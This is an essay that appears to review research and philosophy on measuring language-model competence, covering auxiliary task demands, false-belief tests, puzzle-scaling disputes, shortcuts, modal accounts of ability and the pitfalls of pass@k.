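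They also found that the same push can work in one context and fail in another, or make the concept less likely. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", a push towards "green" had 3.2 times as much effect at the word "green" as at the end of the sentence. So an intervention that fails in one place is weak evidence that the model never uses the information. A successful push is stronger evidence that the model does use it, though the push may create a hidden state that would never arise in normal use. Choo and colleagues made no interventions, and say their results don't show whether models use the information when choosing tools.

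### Weights and token budget

Katzir also argues that people can recover from a mistake when given more time, whereas "further time and resources are of no use" to a language model. This is true when the model produces a single token, because the calculation passes once through a fixed number of layers. But a model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, and Hu and Levy point out that this can correct its errors.

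The multiplication 4,827 × 396 shows why writing out intermediate steps might help. A model that has to answer immediately must produce the first digit before any intermediate result exists in the text. If it can write first, it can work out 4,827 × 400 = 1,930,800 and 4,827 × 4 = 19,308, then subtract to get 1,911,492. Each step needs much less calculation than the whole problem, and later steps can use the results already written.

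Letting a language model write more tokens is much like giving Miller and Chomsky's device more memory. On this view, the model's competence lies in its weights, and its token budget (the number of tokens it may write) limits how much working it can write down. If a model solves 2% of problems with a 500-token limit and 60% with a 4,000-token limit, the shorter limit prevented it from showing most of what it could do.

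The number of layers is a different kind of limit. Millière cites a result by Hahn (2020) that a transformer, the type of network behind virtually all modern language models, can't represent nested structure in general unless it gets more layers or more attention heads (the parts that combine information from different tokens) as the text gets longer. Yao and colleagues showed in 2021 that transformers can handle nesting up to a limited depth, which resembles Miller and Chomsky's device with room for a fixed number of levels. We can raise the token budget without changing the weights, but adding layers normally means training new weights, so we can't easily separate the number of layers from what the model has learned.

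Context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, is also an external limit. If the first page of a contract no longer fits, a model's failure to quote that page shows nothing about its ability to read contracts. A model has better access to text that does fit than a human listener has to a long sentence. Hu and Levy mention an experiment in which researchers reproduced human difficulty with nested sentences by degrading a model's record of the context.

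The comparison with paper has its own problems. Extra tokens may help without storing any working, as when the single word "Alright" raised a model's scores in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Researchers could check for this by replacing the working with filler of the same length. Written reasoning can also misrepresent why a model gave its answer. Finally, using paper well is a skill. Training a model to write better working changes its weights, so its improvement does not come only from having more paper.

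An unlimited budget would also make competence too easy to have. A very simple program with endless paper could eventually prove any provable theorem by listing every possible proof and checking each in turn, but few people would call it a competent mathematician. Defenders of this view need to limit the budget or require the model to use the extra room for the method it already uses.

### When the measurements disagree

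Suppose that researchers test one model on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are missing". A probe identifies whether the subject is singular or plural in 97% of them. The model gives the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one in 80%. When the researchers show it the correct and incorrect versions of a sentence and ask which is better, it is right 55% of the time, or 90% if it is allowed to write 500 tokens first.

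On Hu and Levy's proposal, the 80% reflects the model's competence, and the 55% shows that it is bad at reporting what it has learned. He and colleagues would measure competence by the 97% and say that the probabilities also understate it. Someone who treats tokens as paper would point to the rise from 55% to 90%, since the weights stayed the same. Katzir could reply that the model is doing several different tasks and is better at some than at others.

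Interventions could settle part of this disagreement. Suppose researchers find that changing the represented number of "keys" doesn't affect the verb at any layer or in any context they try, but changing the represented number of "cabinet" does. Then the model is probably matching the verb to the nearest noun. If the two nouns have the same number in 80% of the test sentences, that would explain the model's 80% accuracy, and the probe's 97% accuracy would reflect information the model doesn't use to choose the verb.

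## What success and failure show about competence

A model that matches each verb to the nearest noun can score 80% on subject–verb agreement without tracking the subject. A model that does track the subject can fail because of how testers pose the question. Psychologists who test people look out for both problems. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers who test language models mostly look out for undeserved successes and treat failures as proof of a missing competence. They call this habit auxiliary oversight, meaning that researchers overlook auxiliary factors, which are influences outside the competence that can lower performance.

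### Comparing people and models fairly

Psychologists who compare species try to give each animal a fair version of the test. Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines need the same care, and experiments on nested sentences show why.

In "The keys that the man holds are for his car", one subject and verb sit between another subject and its verb. "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car" puts three more words between the inner subject and its verb. Lakretz and colleagues tested five variants of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa on such sentences in 2022, according to Lappin's *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026). The models were nearly perfect on the short version but fell below chance on the long one, meaning they mostly preferred the wrong verb. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*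 (2021) reports that people also make more mistakes on the long sentences but stay above chance.

Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people in these experiments had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only bare sentences. He tested two versions of another model, Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion weights, and put either two or eight example sentences in the prompt. With two examples, the smaller version did at least as well as people, and the larger one did better than people on almost every structure. Both versions did better with eight examples. They also handled deeper nesting than researchers had tried on people.

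The two example sentences could hardly have taught Chinchilla English agreement, and they contained less information than the instructions people had received. Chinchilla probably already had the knowledge it needed, and the examples led it to use that knowledge. This doesn't show that GPT-2, an older and smaller model, would have succeeded with the same examples.

### Auxiliary task demands

An auxiliary task demand is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. For example, an arithmetic test that presents its problems as stories about shopping also requires reading. Larger numbers make the test harder without adding an auxiliary demand, because working with them is still arithmetic.

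Such demands hurt younger children more than older ones. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether they also hurt weaker models more. They gave 13 base models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, a more and a less demanding version of each test. For number patterns and trick questions, the model had to write the answer in the more demanding version, while the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to a few listed answers in the less demanding one. (In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though $3 comes to mind first.) For grammar and word prediction, they compared prompted answers with direct probabilities, as Hu and Levy had done.

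Models generally did better on the less demanding versions, and this "demand gap" tended to shrink as models got larger. Hu and Frank measured the gap in odds, the ratio of right to wrong answers, so that a rise from 50% to 80% counts the same as one from 80% to 94%. In percentage points, the gap could shrink just because strong models have little room left to improve. The trend was statistically significant for number patterns and word prediction, and narrowly so for grammar. It was not significant for trick questions, where larger models were strongly biased toward the intuitive wrong answer. The trend was also mostly absent in the Pythia family.

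Some of the gap on number patterns may come from guessing. A model that understands nothing will sometimes pick the right answer from a list by luck, but will almost never write it that way. Guessing can't explain the grammar result, because both versions of that test had two options.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports a much larger effect. In its test, the model has to say what one character thinks another believes about an object's colour. The base model Qwen2.5-7B usually named the object's real colour, so it was right 9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The instruction-tuned version scored 94%. Instruction tuning changes the weights, so this comparison alone can't show that the base model already had the ability. But base models with 7 and 14 billion weights could reach the top score when the prompt laid out the reasoning.

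### One word in a false-belief test

In a classic false-belief test, Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. A child who understands that Maxi can be wrong says he will look in the blue cupboard.

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 open models on 12 such stories, each in 16 versions. In half the versions the main character is away when the object moves and so has a false belief, while in the other half the character watches and has a true belief. The last sentence began either "X thinks the book is in the" or "X goes to get the book from the", and the researchers compared the models' probabilities for the two places as its ending.

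The training data for one of the model families, OLMo 2, is public, so the researchers could check that the stories weren't in it. The OLMo 2 base models scored as follows. The averages in the last two columns come from the other four.

| Model size | False belief, "goes" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes" | True belief, "thinks" | Average, "goes" | Average, "thinks" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
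| 1B | 25.0% | 29.2% | 77.1% | 75.0% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| 7B | 4.2% | 56.2% | 100% | 68.8% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| 13B | 54.2% | 93.8% | 89.6% | 18.8% | 71.9% | 56.3% |
| 32B | 83.3% | 97.9% | 75.0% | 35.4% | 79.2% | 66.7% |

The 7B model gets 4% of false-belief questions right when the stories use "goes", but changing one phrase raises its score to 56%. A tester who used only the first wording would have thought the model almost unable to do the task. A tester who gave the 13B model only false-belief stories with "thinks" would have found that it did better than people, who get 83% of false-belief questions right. But with the same wording, the 13B model is usually wrong when the character has watched the object move.

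The averages are more informative. A model that ignores what the character saw and always names the object's real location gets every true-belief question right and every false-belief question wrong, so it averages 50%. With "goes", the 7B model does almost exactly this. The 32B model averages 79%, so it must be using information about what the character saw, though not reliably.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the word "thinks" influences the model's answer. People tend to say "Alex thinks Bo went to the store" when they doubt it, and "Alex knows" when they don't. A model that has learned this pattern will lean towards the place where the object isn't, which helps with false beliefs and hurts with true ones. To test this, they measured how an instruction-tuned 7B model's hidden states differ between the "thinks" and "goes" versions of 11 stories, then added the difference while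 the model processed the twelfth. When the twelfth story used "goes", this raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones.

In their view, the models may still reason about beliefs, and the word "thinks" may sometimes interfere. That is plausible for the 32B model, but the 7B base model showed little ability for the word to interfere with.

### Puzzles that outgrow the answer

A more public dispute about failure began in 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. They gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size and found that accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 255 for 8 disks and 32,767 for 15.

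Critics replied that a model can reach its output limit when it has to write down every move. They also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the test had no solution, because six or more pairs of travellers can't cross under the puzzle's rules in a boat that holds three.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes tests of both complaints. When given only river crossings that have a solution, the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models were allowed to work in stages, so that no single answer had to contain all the moves, but they still ran into trouble at around eight disks. Unsolvable puzzles therefore explain much of the river-crossing failure, but the output limit explains only some of the Tower of Hanoi failure.

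### Right answers by another route

A simple way to check a success is to remove the material the model is supposed to be interpreting and test it again. Lappin describes a 2025 study by Albaqshi and colleagues, who gave several models quizzes that combined brain scans with written descriptions of patients. The best model, Claude 3.5, scored 76.8% and beat two of three medical experts, but it got the same score without the scans. The quiz therefore gave no evidence that the model could read a scan.

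Tests of logic can have the same weakness. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) cites a finding that GPT-3.5 scored higher on two reasoning benchmarks when prompted to avoid logical reasoning.

In an older case, BERT relied on shared words to judge whether one sentence follows from another. As *Representation in large language models* recounts, McCoy and colleagues (2019) tested BERT on sentence pairs where that shortcut gives the wrong answer, and BERT failed. Talman and colleagues (2021) corrupted BERT's training sentences until they were meaningless, then tested it on normal ones. Its scores stayed implausibly high, according to Lappin, so it must have relied on cues that remain when the meaning is gone.

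A model can also answer correctly because it has memorised the answer. To rule this out, Michal Kosinski had a research assistant write 40 new false-belief stories, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). However, a model can still solve new stories by learning how such stories usually go. In one classic story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, an older model than GPT-4, passed many of the original stories but often missed that a change like this removes the false belief.

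How new a test has to be is unclear. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, suggest that a story may still count as contaminated if it differs from a published one only in its names, but they don't know where to draw the line. They add that people also do better on familiar versions of a task.

Sometimes the training data can show that a model's success doesn't come from memorization alone. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello and left out a quarter of the possible games. When they tested it on ordinary games, 99.98% of its moves were legal. A stored list of positions and replies couldn't do this. The model may still have relied on rules of thumb that work in most positions, since behaviour alone rarely reveals the method. *Representation in large language models* compares this to a driver who reaches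 a school by a new route. She may have a map in her head or may have turned right at every junction.

### One rule, growing problems

Jiang and Zhai propose keeping the rule fixed, making the problems larger and asking each one in more than one way. Each problem gives shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and "Bob is in front of Cal", then asks a yes-or-no question about the people at the two ends of the line. The number of people ranges from 4 to 1,024, with 200 problems at each size. A second version of each problem reverses some statements ("Bob is behind Amy") without changing the answer. Their definition requires a competent model to answer both versions correctly at every size. They stress that a finite test can show that a model fails this condition but can't prove that a model meets it.

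The tests covered six models from the GPT and Qwen families, none of them among the strongest available in late 2026. With 4 people, GPT-4.1 answered both versions correctly 97.0% of the time. With 1,024 people, it answered both correctly 56.8% of the time and exactly one correctly another 32.7% of the time. Average accuracy can hide such inconsistency. GPT-5-mini scored 70% on one version and 72% on the other, but it got about a third of the problems right in only one version.

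Vocabulary mattered too. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" to 78% of the problems, although "yes" was correct for only half of them.

People who understood the rule would also make mistakes with a thousand shuffled statements. Miller and Chomsky would attribute those mistakes to limits of memory, and some of the results fit that explanation. On the original version, GPT-5.4 scored 77.1% when it had to answer immediately, 97.7% when it could write a little reasoning first, and 99.9% when it could write much more. The extra writing helped without any change to the weights, much as pencil and paper help a person.

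With 2,048 people, though, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting scored 94.0% on the original version and 65.0% on the other. It hadn't reached its output limit, and a lack of output space should affect both versions about equally. The wording therefore seems to matter at this size. Jiang and Zhai also changed other aspects of how these problems were presented, so length alone may not be responsible.

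### When a failure may be excused

A failure doesn't count strongly against an ability if something else explains it equally well. Grzankowski and colleagues make this point in reply to people who treat isolated mistakes as proof that language models have no mental abilities. But people can invent an excuse for any failure, and a claim about competence is uninformative if no possible result could count against it.

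An excuse is worth taking seriously if it predicts when performance should improve. For example, models used to miscount the letter r in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues attribute this to tokens. A model may receive the word as three pieces, "str", "aw" and "berry", and so never process its letters separately. If that is right, the model should do much better when the letters are separated by spaces, and it should struggle with other spelling questions about words that are split into pieces. If it still miscounts the spaced-out letters, tokens don't explain that failure.

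A dispute about analogies has the same form. Models do well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABD, so what does IJK become?" Lewis and Mitchell (2024) found that models did worse when the puzzle used a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that they lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the model to count positions, which models do badly without a tool such as a program interpreter. If this explains the failures, a model with an interpreter should do well on the shuffled puzzles, and a model without one should fail even when asked only which letter comes seventh in the new order. Millière and Rathkopf add that people also have to keep count, but can look back at the printed alphabet as they do.

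Millière and Rathkopf describe a clear case of recovery in an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculation as often as researchers choose before it produces a word. In one test, someone puts glow sticks in jars to make lamps but has to get larger jars because something was too big, and the model must fill in what it was. The model preferred "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. The weights and prompt stayed the same, so the earlier mistake came from too little computation.

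Other excuses for a model's failure don't yet come with a prediction to test. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. Models make a similar mistake with a riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the man's injured son, "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and models have given it even when the story says that the mother died. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that in both cases a familiar question triggers a learned answer too quickly. The resemblance to people doesn't excuse the models by itself. There would be evidence for the excuse if models answered correctly when the same facts appeared in a story that didn't sound like the riddle.

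The help must not supply the ability that the test is supposed to measure. Millière and Rathkopf call a demand auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. They also want the cause of failure to lie outside the parts of the system that produce its successes. This matters for the base models that solved belief problems once the prompt laid out the reasoning. If the prompt only showed how to organise an answer, the improvement is good evidence that the model already had the ability. If the prompt already contained the conclusions about what each character believed, the model needed only to copy them. Giving the same prompt to much smaller models could help settle this. If they also reached the top score, the prompt would probably be supplying most of the reasoning.

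### Can heuristics add up to competence?

When a model is found to use shortcuts, people often say that it only appears to have the ability. Millière and Rathkopf warn against one version of this reasoning, which they call mechanistic chauvinism: the assumption that a model lacks real competence if its method differs substantially from the human one. They imagine a model that has learned a general way to add numbers that no person uses. This model can add, because its method works for new numbers. A model that has memorised a huge table of sums can't add in this sense, because it has no answer for a sum outside the table.

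Competence therefore depends on the range of cases a method handles, and some shortcuts handle a very wide range. Jiang and Zhai point out that their questions allow one. If Amy and Dan are at the two ends of a line, a reader can tell which of them is at the front by finding one statement that mentions Amy and checking whether it puts her in front of or behind the other person. This works however long the line is. A model that used the shortcut correctly would be fully competent at questions about the two ends of the line, but couldn't answer most questions about two people in the middle.

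*Representation in large language models* argues that a heuristic's robustness depends on the task and the setting. The word-overlap shortcut is a good explanation of why BERT did well on standard tests. The sentence pairs on which the shortcut fails matter much more when the question is whether BERT understood the sentences.

A collection of heuristics is harder to assess, because each heuristic may cover cases that the others miss. In *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, on nested sentences. The networks could handle greater distances between subject and verb than any they had seen in training, but none could reliably handle deeper nesting. The researchers concluded that a network can handle limited nesting without learning the general rule.

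People struggle beyond about three clauses too, so a limit on depth doesn't by itself distinguish a rule from a collection of heuristics. Of Miller and Chomsky's devices M and M*, only M, which has the general rule, improves with extra memory. The corresponding test for a language model is to let it reason more without changing its weights. If it then solves larger problems, its methods work beyond the cases for which it might have learned separate tricks. GPT-5.4 passed this test on Jiang and Zhai's problems with up to 1,024 people, in both wordings.

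## Ability as possibility

Suppose researchers knew exactly how a model works, and also knew that it solves a certain problem in 2% of samples. They could still disagree about whether it can solve the problem, because they might mean different things by "can". On the simplest philosophical account, to say that someone can do something is to say that it is possible for them to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) states this modal account roughly as follows:

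S can do A if and only if S does A in some possible situation that meets condition C.

A possible situation is any way things could be, including the way they actually are. Without condition C, the account would imply that people have many abilities they lack. Someone who has never touched a piano can't play a sonata today, but there is a possible situation in which they have practised for twenty years and play one well. Condition C excludes such situations by holding fixed facts such as how much training the person has had.

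### What the condition holds fixed

The philosopher David Lewis (1976) and the linguist Angelika Kratzer (1977) argued that C, the set of facts held fixed, depends on the context of the conversation. Suppose someone has stolen Jane's bike. If her doctor asks whether she can ride a bike, the question is about her body and her training, so C includes facts about those but not the theft, and the answer is yes. If a friend asks whether she can cycle over this afternoon, C also includes the theft, and the answer is no.

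The doctor is asking about a general ability, which people keep when circumstances prevent them from using it. The friend is asking about a specific ability, which requires being in a position to do the thing here and now. A trained tennis player who is miles from the nearest racquet has the general ability to serve. The same player also has the specific ability when standing at the service line with a ball and a racquet.

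The distinction also applies to language models. Suppose a chatbot has a limit of 500 tokens per answer, and the shortest proof of some theorem takes 2,000. If C holds only the model's weights fixed, the model may be able to write the proof. If C also holds the limit fixed, it can't. A developer considering raising the limit wants to know about the general ability, while a user who can't change it needs to know about the specific one.

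Some philosophers object that a person's abilities shouldn't depend on what other people are interested in, since Jane's abilities don't change when the doctor leaves and the friend calls. But context only determines which fact a speaker is asking about. Whether there is a possible situation in which Jane rides a bike with her current body and training doesn't depend on anyone's interests. With models, testers can avoid relying on context by stating the conditions, for example "it can solve this at temperature 1 with a 4,000-token limit".

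In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin describe a version of the account that they think most machine-learning practitioners already use. On this "orthodox analysis", a model can do a task if it does the task reliably, across a range of questions, under at least one set of background conditions.

This version still needs to exclude prompts that supply the answer from condition C. Harding and Sharadin define a prompting strategy as any function that turns questions into inputs for the model. Such a function could compute each sum and turn "23 + 34" into "Write 57". A model that could only copy would then reliably give correct sums, and the orthodox analysis would imply that it can add. Harding and Sharadin reject the orthodox analysis for a related reason and add a requirement about what the model is trying to do.

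### Every model can write every text

A language model converts its scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Any power of e is positive, so every token in the vocabulary gets a positive probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of finitely many of these probabilities, so it is positive too.

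If nothing truncates the sampling, every model can write every text that fits within its length limit, including a correct proof of any theorem that has a short enough proof. This is true even of an untrained model with random weights. If C holds fixed only the weights and this method of sampling, any two models with the same vocabulary and length limit can write exactly the same texts.

Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the probability that UNIFORM writes a particular 20-token answer is (1/100,000)^20, or 10^−100. A computer that had drawn a billion answers every second since the Big Bang would have had a chance of about 4 × 10^−74 of finding it. Even if a trillion wordings were acceptable, the chance would be only about 4 × 10^−62. Harding and Sharadin conclude that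 UNIFORM has very few abilities, and that having an ability requires some reliability.

Defenders of the modal account could treat such tiny probabilities as zero. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) does this by setting a bound close to zero, below which success at a task counts as statistically impossible. The bound has to apply to the total probability of all correct answers, not to the probability of any one text. Suppose a trained model writes a 1,000-token solution and gives each token a probability of 0.7. That exact text has a probability of about 10^−155, so it is far less likely than UNIFORM's 20-token answer. But the model may still solve the problem often, through other correct texts.

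A bound close to zero may also fail to exclude UNIFORM when answers are short. If a tester reads only the first token, UNIFORM gives the right one on average once in 100,000 samples, and has a 50% chance of giving it at least once in about 69,000 samples.

Strictly speaking, the softmax argument applies only to an ideal sampler. Computers round extremely small probabilities to zero and make their "random" draws with a formula that starts from a number called a seed. If the seed has 64 binary digits, there are about 1.8 × 10^19 possible seeds, so the model can give at most that many different answers to one prompt. Almost all of UNIFORM's 10^100 possible 20-token texts would never appear. A longer seed would make more of them possible, but it would be strange if that gave the model new abilities.

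### Decoding changes what is possible

Truncated sampling makes many texts impossible. Suppose every correct solution begins with a token that top-p sampling discards. With full sampling, 2% of the model's answers might be correct, but with top-p the success rate is zero however many samples the tester draws. Greedy decoding leaves only one possible answer to each prompt, apart from rounding differences. Changing the temperature doesn't make any text impossible as long as it stays above zero, because every token keeps a nonzero probability.

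Truncation can also make a model much better at a task. Suppose a solution takes 1,000 tokens, and at each step the model puts 99% of the probability on tokens that continue it correctly and 1% on tokens that ruin it. Without truncation, the model produces a correct solution about once in 23,000 attempts. If truncation removes only the ruinous tokens, every attempt succeeds, even though the model can now write far fewer texts.

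So on the modal account, whether a model has an ability depends on whether C holds the decoding method fixed. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that turns a sequence of tokens into scores, and treat decoding as a background condition. On their convention, a threshold that blocks every correct solution is like the theft of Jane's bike, because it can remove the specific ability but leave the general one. That seems right for a developer who can change the threshold, but a user who can't change it will never see a correct solution.

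### Kenny's objections

In *Will, Freedom, and Power* (1975), Anthony Kenny argues that ability is not a kind of possibility. He imagines a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime. Whatever happens is possible, so hitting the bull was possible for this player. But the player can't repeat the throw, and Kenny says that the player never had the ability to hit the bull.

Defenders of the modal account can reply that the situation in which the player got lucky doesn't meet condition C, even though it happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in some standard logics of possibility, "it happens" does not imply "it is possible" in the relevant restricted sense.

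Restricting C in this way doesn't help with Kenny's other example. Given a pack of cards, he can pick out on request a card that is either red or black. (Any card will do.) But he can't pick out a red card on request, or a black one. If ability were possibility, this would be a contradiction:

1. He can draw a card that is red or black, so he does this in some situation that meets C.
2. In that situation, the card he draws is either red or black.
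3. If it is red, there is a situation that meets C in which he draws a red card, so he can draw a red card.
4. If it is black, he can draw a black card, for the same reason.

The argument works whatever C is. The logician Mark Brown (1988) avoided it by using sets of situations instead of single ones. On his approach, someone can do A if there is a suitable set of situations and they do A in every one of them. When Kenny takes the top card of a shuffled pack, the card is red or black in every possible situation, but it is not red in all of them or black in all of them. So, as Kenny wanted, he can draw a card that is red or black, but this does not give him the ability to draw a red one or the ability to draw a black one.

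For a language model, the set can be all the answers it might give to one prompt. A model that guesses on a multiple-choice question with four options always picks one of them but doesn't always pick the right one, so it can answer the question but can't answer it correctly. Unfortunately, by this standard, a model that is right 80% of the time can't answer correctly either. Some later versions of the approach require success in enough of the situations, not all.

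### Simple and intentional ability

Another reply to Kenny is that "can" has more than one sense. The philosopher Alfred Mele points out that someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able, in one sense, to roll a six. He calls this a simple ability. An intentional ability also requires some control over the result, though philosophers disagree about how much. Kenny's darts player has the simple ability to hit the bull but not the intentional one. If the modal account is only about simple ability, the darts player is no longer a counterexample.

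English seems to mark this difference. Santorio, in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, observes that we can say of a first-time player "she can hit the bull's eye on this throw", and add that beginners are sometimes lucky. The same remark sounds wrong with "is able to" instead of "can". The blog post *Ability, control, and chance* also distinguishes a weaker sense of ability from a stronger one. It argues that only the stronger sense requires control, and that this control is epistemic, meaning it concerns what the person knows.

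The pack of cards shows why knowledge might matter. Half the cards are red, and nothing stops Kenny from taking one of those, but he doesn't know which they are. Similarly, if a model solves a problem in 2% of samples, about one seed in fifty leads to a correct solution. A user who could set the seed would be free to enter one of those, but couldn't know which ones work without trying them.

### Does success entail ability?

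Some philosophers think Kenny was wrong about luck. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, accepts that hitting one bullseye doesn't give anyone the general ability to hit bullseyes. But he argues that anyone who tries to hit the bullseye on a particular throw and succeeds was able to hit it on that throw.

Mandelkern's evidence comes from judgements about probability. Suppose Susie, who is five, hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws, and she is going to throw a dart at 3 p.m. Mandelkern thinks the chance that she will be able to hit the bullseye is obviously 0.1%. If ability required control, the chance would be zero, because we know that Susie has no real control over where the dart lands.

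People who answer 0.1% might just be estimating the chance that Susie will hit the bullseye. To rule this out, Mandelkern supposes there is only a 50% chance that she throws at all. The chance that she hits the bullseye is then 0.05%, but the chance that she can hit it still seems to be 0.1%.

Mandelkern treats the cards in the same way. If Alice is about to draw a card at random, there is a 50% chance that she can draw a red one. We shouldn't say that she can, but only because we don't know whether it is true. Kenny also gave the example of not knowing whether "seize" has "ei" or "ie" and guessing correctly half the time. He thought that he couldn't spell the word even when he guessed right, while Mandelkern thinks there is at least a 50% chance that he can spell it on any given occasion.

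These judgements are Mandelkern's own, supported by informal polling, so they are not strong evidence about how people use the word. If they are right, they also count against the modal account. We are certain that it is possible for Susie to hit the bullseye, so on the modal account we should be certain that she can. Similarly, the modal account implies that a model with a 2% success rate can definitely solve the problem on its next attempt, while Mandelkern's approach implies a 2% chance that it can. He concludes that an account based on what happens if a person tries is more promising.

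In *Does Success Entail Ability?*, Boylan takes a position between Kenny's and Mandelkern's. He agrees that after a player hits a lucky bullseye, it is hard to deny that the player was able to hit it on that throw. He also points out that "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will" sounds absurd. Both observations suggest that success entails ability.

Suppose we divide a dartboard into a million numbered regions, and a player who never misses the board but can't aim is about to throw. The dart will land in some region. If success entailed ability, there would have to be a particular region that the player can hit, and Boylan says that claiming this would be an incredible boast. His solution is that before the throw, nothing has settled where the dart will land, so "the player can hit region 412,007" is neither true nor false. If the dart lands there, it becomes true that the player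 was able to hit it.

On Boylan's view, if a model solves a problem 2% of the time, it would be indeterminate whether it can solve it on its next attempt. If that attempt succeeded, it would be true afterwards that the model had been able to solve it. The random seed may already determine the answer, but the outcome still counts as unsettled because Boylan uses "settled" in an everyday sense that ignores such details.

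The evidence about past success is weaker than it looks. In English, "she was able to hit it" often just means she managed to hit it. Santorio suggests that this feature of grammar may affect the judgements Boylan relies on.

Mandelkern and Boylan both discuss specific abilities, while people who evaluate models usually want to know about general ones. One lucky sample is not enough to show a general ability on anyone's view. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability accordingly, as a consistent pattern in a model's behaviour over groups of similar test items.

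### Possibility with a budget

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct, so it measures possibility within a fixed number of attempts. As k increases, it approaches 100% for any model with a success rate above zero, including UNIFORM. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 50% chance of solving it at least once in about 34 samples, and a 95% chance in about 148. Anyone who uses pass@k to decide what a model can do therefore has to choose both the number of samples and the minimum score that counts as being able to do it.

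Sometimes the situation determines how many tries are allowed. If a bank card locks after three wrong PINs, a thief who tries three different four-digit codes has a 0.03% chance of guessing the right one. With 10,000 tries, the thief would be certain to find it. The bank has no reason to care that the thief is only guessing. Harding and Sharadin make a similar point about harmful outputs such as hate speech, which may concern evaluators if a model produces them in even one situation.

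In tests of reasoning, however, lucky guesses can make pass@k very misleading. The table compares a model that finds a genuine solution 2% of the time with two that guess at random.

| Samples (k) | Genuine solution, p = 0.02 | Guess among four options, p = 0.25 | Guess a whole number from 0 to 999, p = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 14.9% | 90.0% | 0.8% |
| 34 | 49.7% | over 99.9% | 3.3% |
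| 256 | 99.4% | about 100% | 22.6% |
| 1,024 | about 100% | about 100% | 64.1% |

With eight samples, the model that guesses among four options scores 90%, while the model that sometimes finds a genuine solution scores 15%. The last column is relevant to the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would rarely find the right answer in a few samples, but in 1,024 samples it would find it at least once on nearly two thirds of the problems.

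### Excluding guesses but keeping rare solutions

A minimum success rate would not exclude guessing, because any minimum low enough to admit the 2% model also admits the model that guesses among four options and is right about 25% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* has a second threshold, above which success counts as reliable rather than lucky. If that threshold is above 25%, it excludes the guessing model, but it also excludes the 2% model, whose rare solutions are genuine.

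Testers could instead check whether a model does better than chance. Suppose that a model solves a four-option question 2% of the time and guesses at random otherwise. It will be right 26.5% of the time, but testers would need over 3,000 samples to distinguish this reliably from the 25% expected by chance. They would also have to shuffle the options, since a model that tends to answer "C" will beat chance on any question where C is correct.

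It seems better to restrict how the success comes about. Santorio proposes that "S is able to do A" requires some state of S to be causally sufficient for A, given favourable background conditions. An expert's intention to hit the target is sufficient if there is no sudden gust of wind, but a beginner's is not, because the result also depends on chance. Santorio leaves agency out of the condition because we also say that steel is able to withstand a pressure of 100 tons. We could therefore apply his condition to a language model without deciding whether the model is an agent.

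Applied strictly to sampled answers, the condition would exclude too much. Even when a model succeeds 80% of the time, its state before sampling is not sufficient for a correct answer. A weaker condition would count a correct sample only if it meets three requirements:

- The prompt and other background conditions don't supply the answer.
- The sample contains correct working that leads to the answer.
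- The working depends on the details of the problem.

A model can meet this condition even if it needs luck to find the decisive idea, as long as it can complete the solution once it has written the idea down.

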